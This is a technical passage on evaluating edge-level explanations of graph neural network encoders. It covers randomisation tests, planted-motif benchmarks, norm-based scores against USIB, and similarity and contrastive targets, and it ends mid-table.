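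Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's layers, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are.

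Guided backpropagation was among the best methods for edges in *Measuring What Matters*, but it failed the randomisation test on images. These results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ and the method has few negative gradients to clip in a two-layer graph network. Anyone who uses it on a deeper encoder should still run both kinds of test.

#### When the target ignores the weights

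On an unweighted graph, every edge weight is 1, so the edge weights cannot create a pattern in the scores, but the shape of the graph still can. In the earlier network with identical node features, norm gradients rank edges by degree whatever the model's weights are. They therefore fail the randomisation test completely, even though they describe the norm correctly.

A failure can therefore come from the attribution method or from the target. Repeating the removal test on the randomised encoder can show which. If the scores correctly predict which edges shorten its embeddings, the attribution method works and the norm depends mainly on the architecture. If they don't, the method is suspect.

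*GNN-VIEW* adds a useful control. It randomises all the weights at once with five different seeds, then compares the trained model's explanations with the random models' and the random models' with one another. The second comparison shows how similar explanations are when only the architecture and the input are shared, without any training. On the weather model, the trained model's integrated gradients explanations were always less similar to the random models' than the random models' were to one another, so training had changed them.

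The choice of correlation matters too. Most inputs to the weather model are too far away to affect a given prediction, so their scores are almost zero in every model. These near-zero scores would inflate a rank correlation, and *GNN-VIEW* uses Pearson's correlation instead. When comparing edge scores, one can leave out the edges that cannot reach the target node.

#### Limits of the randomisation test

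A method that gave every edge a random score would pass the randomisation test perfectly. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that noisy explanations can do well because of their noise. It also found that randomising only the top layers leaves some of the network's internal activity nearly unchanged, so explanations with little noise should stay partly similar. Randomising the whole encoder avoids this problem. Running the method twice on the same trained encoder helps detect random noise. Gradients give identical scores both times, but GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that its rankings from different starts were often only weakly correlated.

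Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels and checked whether the explanations differed from those of a normally trained classifier. An encoder trained without labels can't be tested this way, but one could instead train a second encoder on graphs with randomly rewired edges, keeping every node's degree the same. If the edge scores for real graphs were the same with both encoders, they would reflect little beyond the degrees and features that both encoders had seen in training.

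### Comparing with planted motifs

Researchers know which edges determine the label in synthetic data because they design the data. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) uses two typical datasets. In BA-Shapes, 80 house-shaped motifs are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the correct explanation is the set of edges in the house. In Infection, a few nodes are infected, and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the node in question. The usual measure treats each score as a prediction of whether the edge belongs to the correct explanation.

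Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong*, objected that a network may solve the task without using all of the planted edges, or any of them. Suppose it has to distinguish graphs with a house (a square with a triangular roof) from graphs with a ring of five nodes, and the rest of each graph contains no triangles. The network then only needs to find a triangle. A faithful explanation would highlight the roof's three edges and miss the house's other three. For a graph with a ring, the evidence is the absence of a triangle, which no existing edge represents.

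#### Closing off the alternatives

Better datasets leave the network fewer alternatives to the intended evidence. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator designed to avoid known problems of this kind. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) used ShapeGGen to make graphs with triangles or pentagons, and created the negative examples by removing one random edge from every motif. Since any edge could be missing, the network can no longer recognise a motif from only part of it.

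Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, avoid the objection by setting the network's weights by hand, so that in each layer a node takes the majority label of its neighbours. They count an edge as important if it belongs to a set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, where removing only part of the set would not. For example, a node with three red neighbours and one blue one is red. Removing the edges to any two of the red neighbours produces a tie, so all three edges count as important, although removing just one would leave the node red.

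On the citation network Cora, integrated gradients identified the important edges with an area under the precision–recall curve of 99.5%. On OGBN-ArXiv, a larger and denser citation network, this fell to 92.1%, compared with 97.5% for layer-wise relevance propagation and 95.3% for GNNExplainer. In many of the errors, a method correctly gave no importance to an edge leading into the target node, but gave some to edges further back whose messages could reach the target only through that edge. Setting these scores back to the threshold raised integrated gradients to 96.9%.

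They recommend the precision–recall curve because important edges are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edges are important and a method highlights them along with 10 others. Its false positive rate is only about 1%, which looks excellent on a ROC curve, but half of the highlighted edges are unimportant.

#### Easy benchmarks and large inputs

Tortorella (2025) argues that synthetic datasets are too easy and make explanation methods look better than they are. Realistic datasets with known explanations are so scarce that one method can outperform another by chance.

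The way the motif differs from its surroundings can also favour a method. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals in simulated gene networks and scored the nodes. When a single gene determined the label, saliency ranked it first every time, and integrated gradients did so 70% of the time. When the signal covered a whole pathway, integrated gradients put 72% of the total score on the correct genes, and saliency put 46%. But the pathway genes had raised values, and integrated gradients multiply by the distance from the baseline, so the method may have gained some of its advantage from large inputs. On an unweighted graph all edge weights are equal, so this advantage disappears.

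#### Motifs and the norm

Faber and colleagues' objection is even stronger for embeddings, because the encoder may not have been trained to make its norm depend on the motif. Before using a planted motif to judge norm scores, one should check whether deleting the motif's edges lowers the norm more than deleting equally many edges elsewhere. If the motif has no special effect on the norm, a method that singles it out is unfaithful.

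### Training a new network on the explanations

Zhang and colleagues use planted and expert-annotated motifs differently, proposing to judge an explanation by whether it helps a new network generalise.

1. Train a classifier on one range of graphs, such as light molecules, and explain its predictions.
2. Find the most common connected pattern among the highlighted nodes. Then train a new classifier with a penalty on its gradients at all nodes outside that pattern.
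3. Test both classifiers on a different range, such as heavy molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage by which the new classifier's accuracy exceeds the old one's.

They trained 11,200 models on four datasets. With the correct motifs as guidance, attention networks improved by 0.01% to 10.6% in the main results. Explanations from the eight methods they tested usually helped less, and input times gradient made the classifier worse on two of the four ranges of molecular weight in MUTAG. On the dataset with triangles, many methods scored exactly zero because their common pattern was a three-node path, which occurs almost everywhere, so no nodes were left to penalise.

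The published scores are probably too favourable. For each training range, Zhang and colleagues report the best result from the three other ranges, and the best of three noisy results tends to be positive even if the guidance has no effect.

More importantly, the score does not measure faithfulness. If a classifier relies on a misleading shortcut, a faithful explanation highlights the shortcut. A new classifier trained to use that shortcut will generalise badly, so the explanation gets a low score even though it describes the first classifier correctly. The method is useful for finding what causes a label, but it requires labels and a classifier, so it cannot evaluate an encoder's edge scores directly.

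### Four measurements for an embedding

For a class score, the removal test measures the same number that the attribution explains. For an embedding $z$ explained through its norm, people usually care about more than the norm, so one measurement is not enough. After each removal, one should compute the new embedding $z'$ and report four quantities:

- the change in norm, $\lVert z \rVert - \lVert z' \rVert$
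- the distance moved, $\lVert z - z' \rVert$
- the angle $\theta$ between $z$ and $z'$
- the change in a downstream prediction, such as a class probability

For the last one, the classifier should stay as it was after training on the original embeddings. Refitting it would let it compensate for the removal. (Another option is to train and test on the reduced graphs, which measures how much useful information they retain.)

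The first three quantities are related:

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \big(\lVert z \rVert - \lVert z' \rVert\big)^2 + 2\,\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert z' \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the part of the squared distance due to a change in length, and the second is the part due to a change in direction. An edge that changes the norm a lot therefore moves the embedding at least as far, but an edge can also move the embedding far without changing its norm much.

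Suppose three edges add the vectors $(3, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so the embedding is $z = (5, 2)$. A classifier uses only the second coordinate and computes the probability that the graph is toxic as $\sigma(z_2 - 1) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

| Edge removed | Norm gradient | Drop in norm | Distance moved | Angle turned | Share of squared distance due to length | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
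| First | 2.79 | 2.56 | 3 | 23.2° | 73% | 0.73 |
| Second | 1.86 | 1.78 | 2 | 11.9° | 79% | 0.73 |
| Third | 0.74 | 0.39 | 2 | 21.8° | 4% | 0.27 |

The norm gradients rank the edges by how much removing each one shortens the embedding (rank correlation 1), so they are faithful to the norm. But they are not faithful to the embedding as a whole, because removing the third edge moves the embedding as far as removing the second and turns it almost twice as much, yet the third edge has less than half the second's score. The third edge is also the only one that affects the prediction. The gradients have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the angle and −0.87 with the change in probability.

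Edge scores can be faithful to an embedding's norm without being faithful to the embedding itself, so each claim needs its own evidence. A large drop in norm supports only the first claim. To support the second, removing the top-scored edges must also move or turn the embedding more than removing the same number of edges chosen at random, and more than removing the same number chosen by degree. Raw distances have no natural scale, so it helps to divide them by the typical distance between the embeddings of two different graphs. A move of 2 is large if embeddings are usually 3 apart, but negligible if they are usually 50 apart.

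Together, these results also help locate a problem. If the scores don't predict the drop in norm, the attribution is at fault, perhaps because the gradients are zero at the full graph or because weighting edges and removing them affect node degrees differently. If the scores predict the drop in norm but not the distance or angle, the target needs to change, because attributing the norm more accurately won't help. If they predict all three but not the change in the downstream classifier's output, the classifier is using directions that account for little of the embedding's movement, and its class score is a better target.

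## How norm-based edge scores performed against other methods

In 2022, Zheng and colleagues compared norm-based edge scores with other ways of explaining graph encoders. On synthetic graphs, most of the norm-based scores found the edges of a planted motif about as often as random guessing would, while the researchers' own method, USIB, found more of them. But the experiment measured how well the highest-scoring edges reveal a graph's class, not whether the scores accurately reflect each edge's effect on the norm.

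### The encoders, the data and the methods

The experiment used four datasets and three encoders trained without labels (InfoGraph, GraphCL and AD-GCL). Each encoder had three layers that sum messages, followed by sum pooling. This is a hard case for norm-based scores because summing tends to make the embedding's norm grow with the number of nodes and edges.

The two most important datasets here are Mutagenicity and BA3. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. BA3 comes from *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, and contains 3,000 synthetic graphs. Each is a Barabási–Albert graph with a house, cycle or grid motif attached, and the motif determines the label. Barabási–Albert graphs are random graphs that grow by linking new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which creates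 hubs.

Zheng and colleagues applied integrated gradients, saliency and GradCam (here, gradient times edge weight) to the embedding's norm. They also ran explainers designed for classifiers, including GNNExplainer, and gave them the labels. USIB used no labels and took the full embeddings rather than their norms.

### What USIB maximises

USIB stands for unsupervised subgraph information bottleneck. It looks for a subgraph $S$ that reveals a lot about the embedding $Z$ while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the graph $G$:

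$$\max_S\ I(Z;S) - \beta\, I(G;S).$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$, averaged over many graphs. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for keeping more of the graph. In an information bottleneck for a classifier, the label replaces $Z$.

For example, suppose every graph has a motif (a house or a ring) and a tail (long or short). All four combinations are equally common, so the motif and the tail each carry one bit of information. The table gives the objective's value for $\beta = 0.5$.

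| Part of the graph kept | Embedding records only the motif | Embedding records motif and tail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Motif | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tail | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole graph | 0 | 1 |

USIB selects the motif if the embedding encodes only the motif, but if the embedding also encodes the tail, keeping the whole graph is best because the objective doesn't weight the motif more than the tail. More generally, if an encoder gives every graph a different embedding, $I(Z;S)$ equals $I(G;S)$. The objective is then $(1-\beta)\,I(G;S)$, which is highest for the whole graph for any $\beta$ below 1.

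Zheng and colleagues use a theoretical analysis to argue that more expressive and robust embeddings lead to explanations with higher fidelity on the labels. This is compatible with the example, because the whole graph preserves all the label information even though it isn't much of an explanation.

In practice, USIB can still produce a useful ranking because it has to estimate both quantities with neural networks, which detect only the information they can learn to extract. USIB also takes more work to set up because these networks must be trained on a collection of graphs, whereas the norm-based methods need only the graph being explained.

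The exact mutual information $I(Z;S)$ has an advantage over the norm. Centring the embeddings or stretching an axis can reorder norm-based scores but leaves $I(Z;S)$ unchanged, because both transformations are invertible. However, mutual information does not measure how far an edge moves the embedding. A shift of 0.001 can carry as much information as a shift of 10 if it distinguishes the same graphs.

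### Two measures of explanation quality

One measure was the accuracy of a classifier on graphs reduced to their highest-scoring edges. Zheng and colleagues computed embeddings of these subgraphs and trained a new classifier on the embeddings. They repeated this for different numbers of retained edges and summarised the results by the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of edges.

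Wang and colleagues had used a similar area for classifiers, but they fed each subgraph to the original classifier, without retraining, and checked whether it still made the same prediction. They kept 10% to 100% of the edges, in ten steps. At 100% every method keeps the whole graph and gets the same result, which pulls the areas closer together.

The other measure, recall, is the share of a motif's edges that rank in a method's top five. If a house motif has six edges and two are in the top five, the recall is 33%. Recall requires known motifs, so Zheng and colleagues could compute it on BA3 but not on the real datasets.

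The table gives the results for InfoGraph, in percent. The middle column shows the range over the three norm-based methods.

| Measure | Norm-based methods | USIB |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy area, Mutagenicity | 67.6–68.9 | 69.6 |
| Accuracy area, BA3 | 76.0–80.6 | 92.6 |
| Recall in the top five, BA3 | 16.2–18.7 | 27.2 |

USIB leads the best norm-based method by 12 percentage points on BA3 but by only 0.7 on Mutagenicity. The way explanations are measured may partly explain the small gap on Mutagenicity. The area cannot be much higher than the accuracy on whole molecules or much lower than the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, so even very different explanations may score only a point or two apart.

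Recall also depends on the encoder. For integrated gradients, it fell to 9.8% with AD-GCL. GNNExplainer reached only 18.8% even though it had access to the labels, so poor recall was not limited to the norm-based scores.

### How often random edges would be right

Recall values this low should be compared with random guessing. Five edges picked at random from a graph with $E$ edges include each motif edge with probability $5/E$, so the expected recall is $5/E$ regardless of motif size. According to the published dataset statistics, BA3 graphs have 29.5 edges on average, which gives $5/29.5$, or about 17%.

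The norm-based scores with InfoGraph are all within two points of this value. In a house with six edges, random picks would find 1.0 edges on average, the best norm-based score would find 1.1, and USIB would find 1.6. Perfect recall is impossible because five picks can cover at most 83% of a house and 42% of a three-by-three grid, which has 12 edges.

The calculation holds only if edges are counted the same way in the average of 29.5 and in the top five. Software often stores an undirected connection as two directed edges, so counting undirected connections in one figure and directed edges in the other changes the chance level by a factor of two.

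| What the average of 29.5 counts | What the top five contains | Expected recall of random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected edges | Undirected edges | 17% |
| Directed edges | Directed edges | 17% |
| Undirected edges | Directed edges | 8.5% |
| Directed edges | Undirected edges | 34% |

In the third case, the norm-based scores with InfoGraph would be about twice as good as guessing. In the fourth, even USIB would be worse than guessing, which makes that case hard to believe.

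Differences in graph size also affect the chance level. If half of the graphs had 20 edges and the other half 39, the average would still be 29.5, but the recall expected by chance would be the mean of 25% and 12.8%, or 18.9%. The true chance level is probably a little above 17%, so a recall of 18.7% is no evidence that the norm-based method detected the motif. Running random scores through the same evaluation code would settle the counting and size questions.

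If the chance level is about 17%, the 9.8% for integrated gradients with AD-GCL is too low for an uninformative ranking. Something must have ranked other edges above the motif's edges fairly consistently. Hubs could have this effect, as in the earlier example where the edges around a hub outranked a triangle. The motif's edges may also shorten the embedding, which would put them at the bottom of a ranking by signed score. Correlating the scores with node degrees would test the first explanation, and repeating the ranking with absolute values would test the second. AD-GCL's cosine loss doesn't explain the result by itself, because GraphCL uses one too.

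### High accuracy without the motif

USIB had an accuracy area of 92.6% on BA3 but a recall of only 27.2%, partly because the two measures cover different numbers of edges. Recall covers only the top five edges, about a sixth of those in an average graph, while the accuracy curve also covers larger subgraphs, which may contain most of the motif. A few of the motif's edges may also be enough to tell the three classes apart.

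Some of USIB's lead may arise because a retrained classifier can learn from the way a method selects edges, even if the edges themselves are irrelevant. Suppose a method keeps three edges from the random part of every graph: a path if the motif is a house, a star if it is a cycle, and three unconnected edges if it is a grid. The new classifier could then identify every motif, although the subgraphs contain none of the motif's edges. USIB's objective rewards any selection that reveals the embedding, including this kind. The norm-gradient method has no training step, so it can't learn to select edges this way. The published results can't be used to determine how much of USIB's lead comes from this effect.

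Randomly chosen edges can also reveal the class. If a method keeps 20% of the edges, it leaves 4 in a graph with 20 edges and 8 in a graph with 40. With sum pooling, the embedding can easily reflect this difference. If graphs with grids tend to have more edges than graphs with houses, the classifier can use the number of remaining edges to help tell them apart, whatever the edge scores are. An accuracy area therefore needs to be compared with a random baseline as much as recall does.

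Retrained accuracy is also a poor test of faithfulness to the norm. If an encoder's norm depends mainly on hubs, a correct explanation of the norm leaves out the motif and scores poorly on both accuracy and recall. The norm-based methods' low scores therefore show that they failed to find evidence for the class, but they may still have explained the norm correctly. Checking this would require removing edges and measuring the change in the norm itself.

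### Class scores on the same graphs

Wang and colleagues' own results on BA3 help separate the effect of the target from that of the attribution method. They explained the predictions of a classifier called ASAP, which identified the motif correctly in every test graph. They compared saliency and GNNExplainer with three more elaborate methods. PGExplainer trains a neural network on many graphs to predict which edges matter. PGM-Explainer perturbs nodes at random and fits a statistical model to the changes in the prediction. ReFine, their own method, trains one edge-scoring network per class and then fine-tunes it on the graph to be explained.

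| Method | Recall in the top five (%) | Accuracy area, original classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.7 | 52.8 |
| Saliency | 24.3 | 51.8 |
| PGM-Explainer | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| PGExplainer | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| ReFine | 30.4 | 63.0 |

Saliency recovered 24.3% of the motif's edges when the target was a class score, compared with at most 18.7% for any norm-based method with InfoGraph. This suggests that the norm, rather than the use of gradients, limited the norm-based methods in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Evidence from other benchmarks supports this. He and Mishne describe saliency as a consistently strong method for explaining classifiers, often better than more sophisticated ones.

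The comparison between ASAP and InfoGraph isn't conclusive, because they are different networks and ASAP was trained with labels. ASAP's computation may depend on the motif more than InfoGraph's does, which would make the motif easier to find with any method. A cleaner experiment would put a linear classifier on top of InfoGraph's embeddings and compute edge gradients through the same encoder for both the class score and the embedding norm. If only the class-score gradients highlighted the motif, the choice of target would explain the difference.

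The table also shows that recall can be low even with an accurate classifier and a class target. GNNExplainer's 15.7% is close to the 18.8% that Zheng and colleagues reported for it, and both are near the chance level. Even ReFine missed more than two thirds of the motif's edges. Some of these misses may be correct, since the network may not use the whole motif. The two measures also rank GNNExplainer and saliency differently, as GNNExplainer has a slightly higher accuracy area but a much lower recall.

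### Later comparisons

No independent group seems to have repeated Zheng and colleagues' test of norm-based edge scores. Two later studies could have included these scores but used other comparison methods, so they neither confirm nor contradict the original numbers.

*Augment to Interpret* (2023) presents INGENIOUS, an encoder that learns edge weights together with its embeddings. A small network gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and the encoder computes the final embedding from the weighted graph, so the weights serve as the explanation. These weights identified the relevant edges better than those from AD-GCL and from a similar method, MEGA, while classification accuracy was about the same. The training loss for INGENIOUS scales every embedding to length 1, so a norm-based explanation would have described a property that the loss ignores.

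The study objects that USIB computes its explanations after training, so they may not reflect what the network really does. Weights that take part in the computation avoid some of this problem, but they still need testing because an edge with a weight of 0.5 still sends messages and may have a large effect. INGENIOUS also cannot explain an encoder that someone else has already trained.

*Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing embeddings as targets. It compares eight explainers with two methods that use the embedding but not its norm. The simpler method, Direct-Align, trains an explainer to find a subgraph whose embedding matches that of the full graph. The other, IDEA, first tries to separate the parts of the embedding that determine the prediction from the rest, then matches only the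 relevant parts. The network was a three-layer graph convolutional network trained as a classifier.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve for identifying edges that experts annotated or that belonged to planted motifs. PGExplainer, which is trained to preserve the predicted class, is the most useful comparison because IDEA uses the same kind of edge-scoring network.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | Direct-Align | IDEA |
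|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.702 | 0.657 | 0.738 |
| Benzene | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.914 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.745 | 0.356 | 0.936 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.809 | 0.799 | 0.887 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.954 |
| Average | 0.800 | 0.712 | 0.886 |

Direct-Align's lower average comes almost entirely from Alkane-Carbonyl, where it ranked the edges worse than chance. Over the other four datasets, Direct-Align averaged 0.800 and PGExplainer 0.814. Matching the whole embedding therefore worked nearly as well as matching the class in most cases, but it could fail badly. Yin and colleagues attribute such failures partly to embeddings that mix relevant and irrelevant structure, and partly to subgraphs whose embeddings differ systematically from those of full graphs.

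These results may not carry over to encoders trained without labels. Training a classifier tends to make its embeddings encode what distinguishes the classes, which makes them easier targets. IDEA also uses the classifier's predictions to select the relevant parts of an embedding, so it can't be applied to an encoder alone. USIB's objective replaced the label with the embedding four years before Yin and colleagues called their work the first to train explainers on graph representations instead of labels.

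Gradients can work well for embedding targets other than the norm. Daza found that, for similarity between nodes, gradient explanations had more predictable effects than explanations based on mutual information, which USIB uses. Other researchers have also studied targets besides the norm. Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues (2024), in *Score-Based Explainability for Graph Representations*, adapted existing edge- and node-scoring methods to find the connected subgraph most responsible for the whole embedding. Kang, Han and Park (2024), in *UNR-Explainer*, looked for the edges that determine which other nodes are nearest to a given node.

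## Explaining similarity, single dimensions or neighbours instead of the norm

People use embeddings to search for similar nodes, train classifiers or find clusters, and they seldom need to know why an embedding has a large norm. For each of these uses, we can choose a target to explain that is closer to their question than the norm. Edge gradients and integrated gradients work with some of these targets, while others need a search or a trained explainer.

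### Why are these two nodes similar?

Similarity search usually ranks nodes by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and that of a query node. For nodes $i$ and $j$, the target is

$$y = \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i \rVert\, \lVert z_j \rVert}.$$

This is a single differentiable number, so one backward pass gives a score for every edge. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the two embeddings scaled to length 1, the edge gradient is

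$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial m_e} = \frac{u_j - y\,u_i}{\lVert z_i \rVert} \cdot \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial m_e} + \frac{u_i - y\,u_j}{\lVert z_j \rVert} \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m_e}.$$

There are two terms because an edge can affect both nodes. The vector $u_j - y\,u_i$ is perpendicular to $z_i$, on the side where $z_j$ lies. An edge therefore gets a positive score if it turns the embeddings towards each other, and no score for making either longer. The norm gradient, by contrast, measures only changes in length.

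One edge contributes $(1, 0)$ to the earlier embedding $(4, 1)$, and another contributes $(0, 1)$. The similarity between this embedding and that of a node whose embedding stays at $(1, 1)$ is 0.857.

| Edge | Norm gradient | Similarity gradient | Change in similarity on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.970 | −0.030 | +0.037 |
| Second | 0.243 | 0.121 | −0.150 |

The first edge ranks far above the second when the norm is explained, but it makes the two nodes slightly less similar. As with cosine similarity to the original embedding, the gradients almost vanish when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, so integrated gradients are better for such pairs.

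#### Signed fidelity and effect overlap

Daza and colleagues tested this target on two-layer graph convolutional networks, which they trained without labels using four methods. The first two were the graph autoencoder and its variational version, which learns a probability distribution for each embedding. The third, Deep Graph Infomax, trains node embeddings to share information with a summary of the whole graph. The fourth, GRACE, makes two altered copies of the graph and trains the two embeddings of each node to match.

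They scored edges with plain gradients, integrated gradients and GNNExplainer, and split the edges at a threshold, which was 0 for the gradient methods and 0.5 for GNNExplainer. They then computed the similarity with only the higher-scoring edges in place ($y_a$) and with only the lower-scoring ones ($y_b$). Their fidelity measures keep the sign of the change:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_a = y_a - y, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_b = y_b - y.$$

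If the signs of the edge gradients are right, the first should be positive and the second negative. Effect overlap measures how well the signs separate over many pairs of nodes. Let $a_+$ and $a_-$ be the numbers of pairs for which keeping the higher-scoring edges raises or lowers the similarity, and $b_+$ and $b_-$ the same numbers for the lower-scoring edges. Then

$$\mathrm{EO} = \frac{\min(a_+, b_+) + \min(a_-, b_-)}{\max(a_+, b_+) + \max(a_-, b_-)}.$$

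Suppose the higher-scoring edges raise the similarity for 98 of 100 pairs and the lower-scoring ones for only 4. The overlap is $(4 + 2)/(98 + 96) = 0.03$. If both sets of edges raise the similarity for every pair, the overlap is 1.

These are the results for Cora with a graph autoencoder.

| Method | $\mathrm{Fid}_a$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_b$ | Effect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.133 | 0.019 | 0.451 |
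| Plain gradients | 0.118 | −0.076 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.279 | −0.067 | 0.013 |

Both gradient methods almost perfectly separated the edges that raise the similarity from those that lower it. Integrated gradients found edges with a larger positive effect, but plain gradients had nearly the same overlap with a fraction of the computation.

Daza and colleagues also give an example from DBpedia50k, a graph of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The plant genera *Lilium* and *Dendrobium* had a similarity of 0.705. Integrated gradients gave the highest scores to the edges that connect them to "Plant" and "Flowering Plant". GNNExplainer selected a few edges, none of them connected to either genus.

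#### Where the signs fail

The results were much worse for some encoders trained with Deep Graph Infomax. One case was the Actor graph, which links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. The others used different architectures: GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' until it combines them, and MixHop, which uses neighbours at several distances in each layer.

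| Graph and architecture | $\mathrm{Fid}_a$, integrated gradients | $\mathrm{Fid}_b$, integrated gradients | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, graph convolutional network | −0.087 | −0.373 | 0.491 | 0.552 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | −0.475 | −0.660 | 0.959 | 0.720 |
| Cora, MixHop | −0.070 | −0.205 | 0.711 | 0.342 |

In all three cases, keeping only the edges with positive scores lowered the similarity on average. Daza and colleagues suggest that Deep Graph Infomax produces poor embeddings where linked nodes tend to differ, as in Actor, but that can't explain the result on Cora, where linked articles usually share a topic. For GraphSAGE, they describe the similarity as fragile because removing almost any edges reduced it. They still prefer gradients to GNNExplainer there because gradients produced larger changes, but those changes lowered the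 similarity, so they don't help someone who wants to raise it.

A gradient estimates the effect of a small change to one edge, but this test removes a large part of the graph at once. Removing only the few highest-scoring edges would test the scores more fairly, and might show that they are sound for Deep Graph Infomax too.

#### A test that suits signed scores

The effect overlap test favours gradients over GNNExplainer because it checks how well a method separates edges that raise the similarity from edges that lower it, and gradients divide edges in this way. GNNExplainer looks for edges that are enough to reproduce the original output. A perfect mask would leave the similarity unchanged except for tiny differences that could have either sign, so the overlap would be high even though the explanation was correct.

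GNNExplainer did not do well by its own standard either. On Cora, the similarity changed by 0.133 on average with the edges it marked as relevant, but by only 0.019 with those it marked as irrelevant. (Increases and decreases cancel in these averages, so the average size of the change would be a better check.)

With the graph autoencoder, both halves of GNNExplainer's split raised the average similarity on all six main graphs. Removing many edges may therefore raise the similarity regardless of which edges they are. The experiments did not include randomly chosen edges, so we don't know how much of the 0.279 rise for integrated gradients comes from the choice of edges. The 0.067 drop for negatively scored edges is harder to explain this way.

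It is also unclear whether the experiments kept selected edges at full weight. The published formulas multiply each edge by its own score instead of by 1. An edge with a gradient of 0.02 would then send only 2% of its message, and an edge with a negative gradient would send its message with the sign reversed. Daza and colleagues describe the procedure as selecting edges, so the formulas may be imprecise. Their code is public, so readers can check.

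The answer also matters for their finding that, with the graph autoencoder, discarding up to 90% of the edges in each group, lowest scores first, barely changed the effects on similarity. If they kept the remaining edges at full strength, a few edges account for most of the explanation. If they multiplied edges by their scores, the discarded edges had hardly any weight to begin with.

### Why is this graph more like one group than another?

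A similarity score for one pair mixes everything that the two graphs have in common, including features that all graphs share. Lin and colleagues' contrastive corpus attribution removes the shared part by comparing two groups. The user chooses a reference set $C$, such as known toxic molecules, and a contrast set $F$, such as harmless ones. The target is the average similarity to the reference set minus the average similarity to the contrast set:

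$$g(m) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \cos\big(z(m), z_c\big) - \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \cos\big(z(m), z_f\big).$$

The target is $w \cdot z / \lVert z \rVert$, where $z$ is the embedding of the graph being explained and $w$ is the average of the reference embeddings minus the average of the contrast embeddings, after scaling each embedding to length 1. One embeds both sets once, holds their embeddings constant, and takes gradients only through the graph being explained. The target behaves like the score of a linear classifier that ignores embedding length, but it needs no training and only a few examples.

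This target can reveal rare nodes that the norm misses. In the earlier example with sum pooling, 20 common nodes had the vector $(1, 0)$ and one unusual node had $(0, 3)$, so the graph's embedding was $(20, 3)$. Suppose the reference graphs have this embedding, and the contrast graphs have $(20, 0)$ because they lack the unusual node. The table gives the gradient with respect to a weight on each node's vector.

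| Node | Gradient of the norm | Gradient of the contrastive target |
|---|---|---|
| Each common node | 0.989 | −0.001 |
| Unusual node | 0.445 | 0.022 |

The common nodes dominate the norm but hardly affect the contrastive target, because both sets contain them.

The edge scores depend on which examples are in the sets. If the toxic molecules in the reference set are also larger than the harmless ones, edges that make the embedding look like that of a large molecule will get high scores too. Matching the sets for size, and for any other property that should not affect the scores, reduces this problem. Repeating the analysis with different examples shows how much the scores depend on the selection.

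It is unclear whether anyone has tried this target on graphs. The formula can be applied to them because it needs only an encoder and two sets of embeddings, but we can't infer from the results on photographs and X-rays how well it would rank edges.

### Which subgraph produces this embedding?

Edge scores can be scattered over a graph, which makes them hard for a chemist to read. Some methods therefore look for one connected piece. SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), does this for classifiers by solving

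$$G^* = \underset{|G_i| < N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathrm{Score}(f, G, G_i),$$

where $f$ is the network, $G$ the graph, $G_i$ a candidate subgraph and $N$ a limit on its size. The score is a Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding the subgraph to different combinations of the other nodes. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all, so the method removes nodes step by step and explores the most promising removals.

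The formula requires a score for each subgraph. A classifier provides a class score, but an encoder outputs a whole vector. Hajiramezanali and colleagues generalise explainers of this kind to whole embeddings with grXAI, which wraps an existing explainer and so needs no new search procedure. They report that it found good explanations across several unsupervised tasks and training methods.

The designer of such an explainer has to decide what makes a subgraph's embedding a good match for the full graph's. Suppose the full graph has the embedding $(6, 3)$, and two subgraphs, A and B, have the embeddings $(2, 1)$ and $(5, 0)$ on their own.

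| Score | Subgraph A | Subgraph B | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.89 | A |
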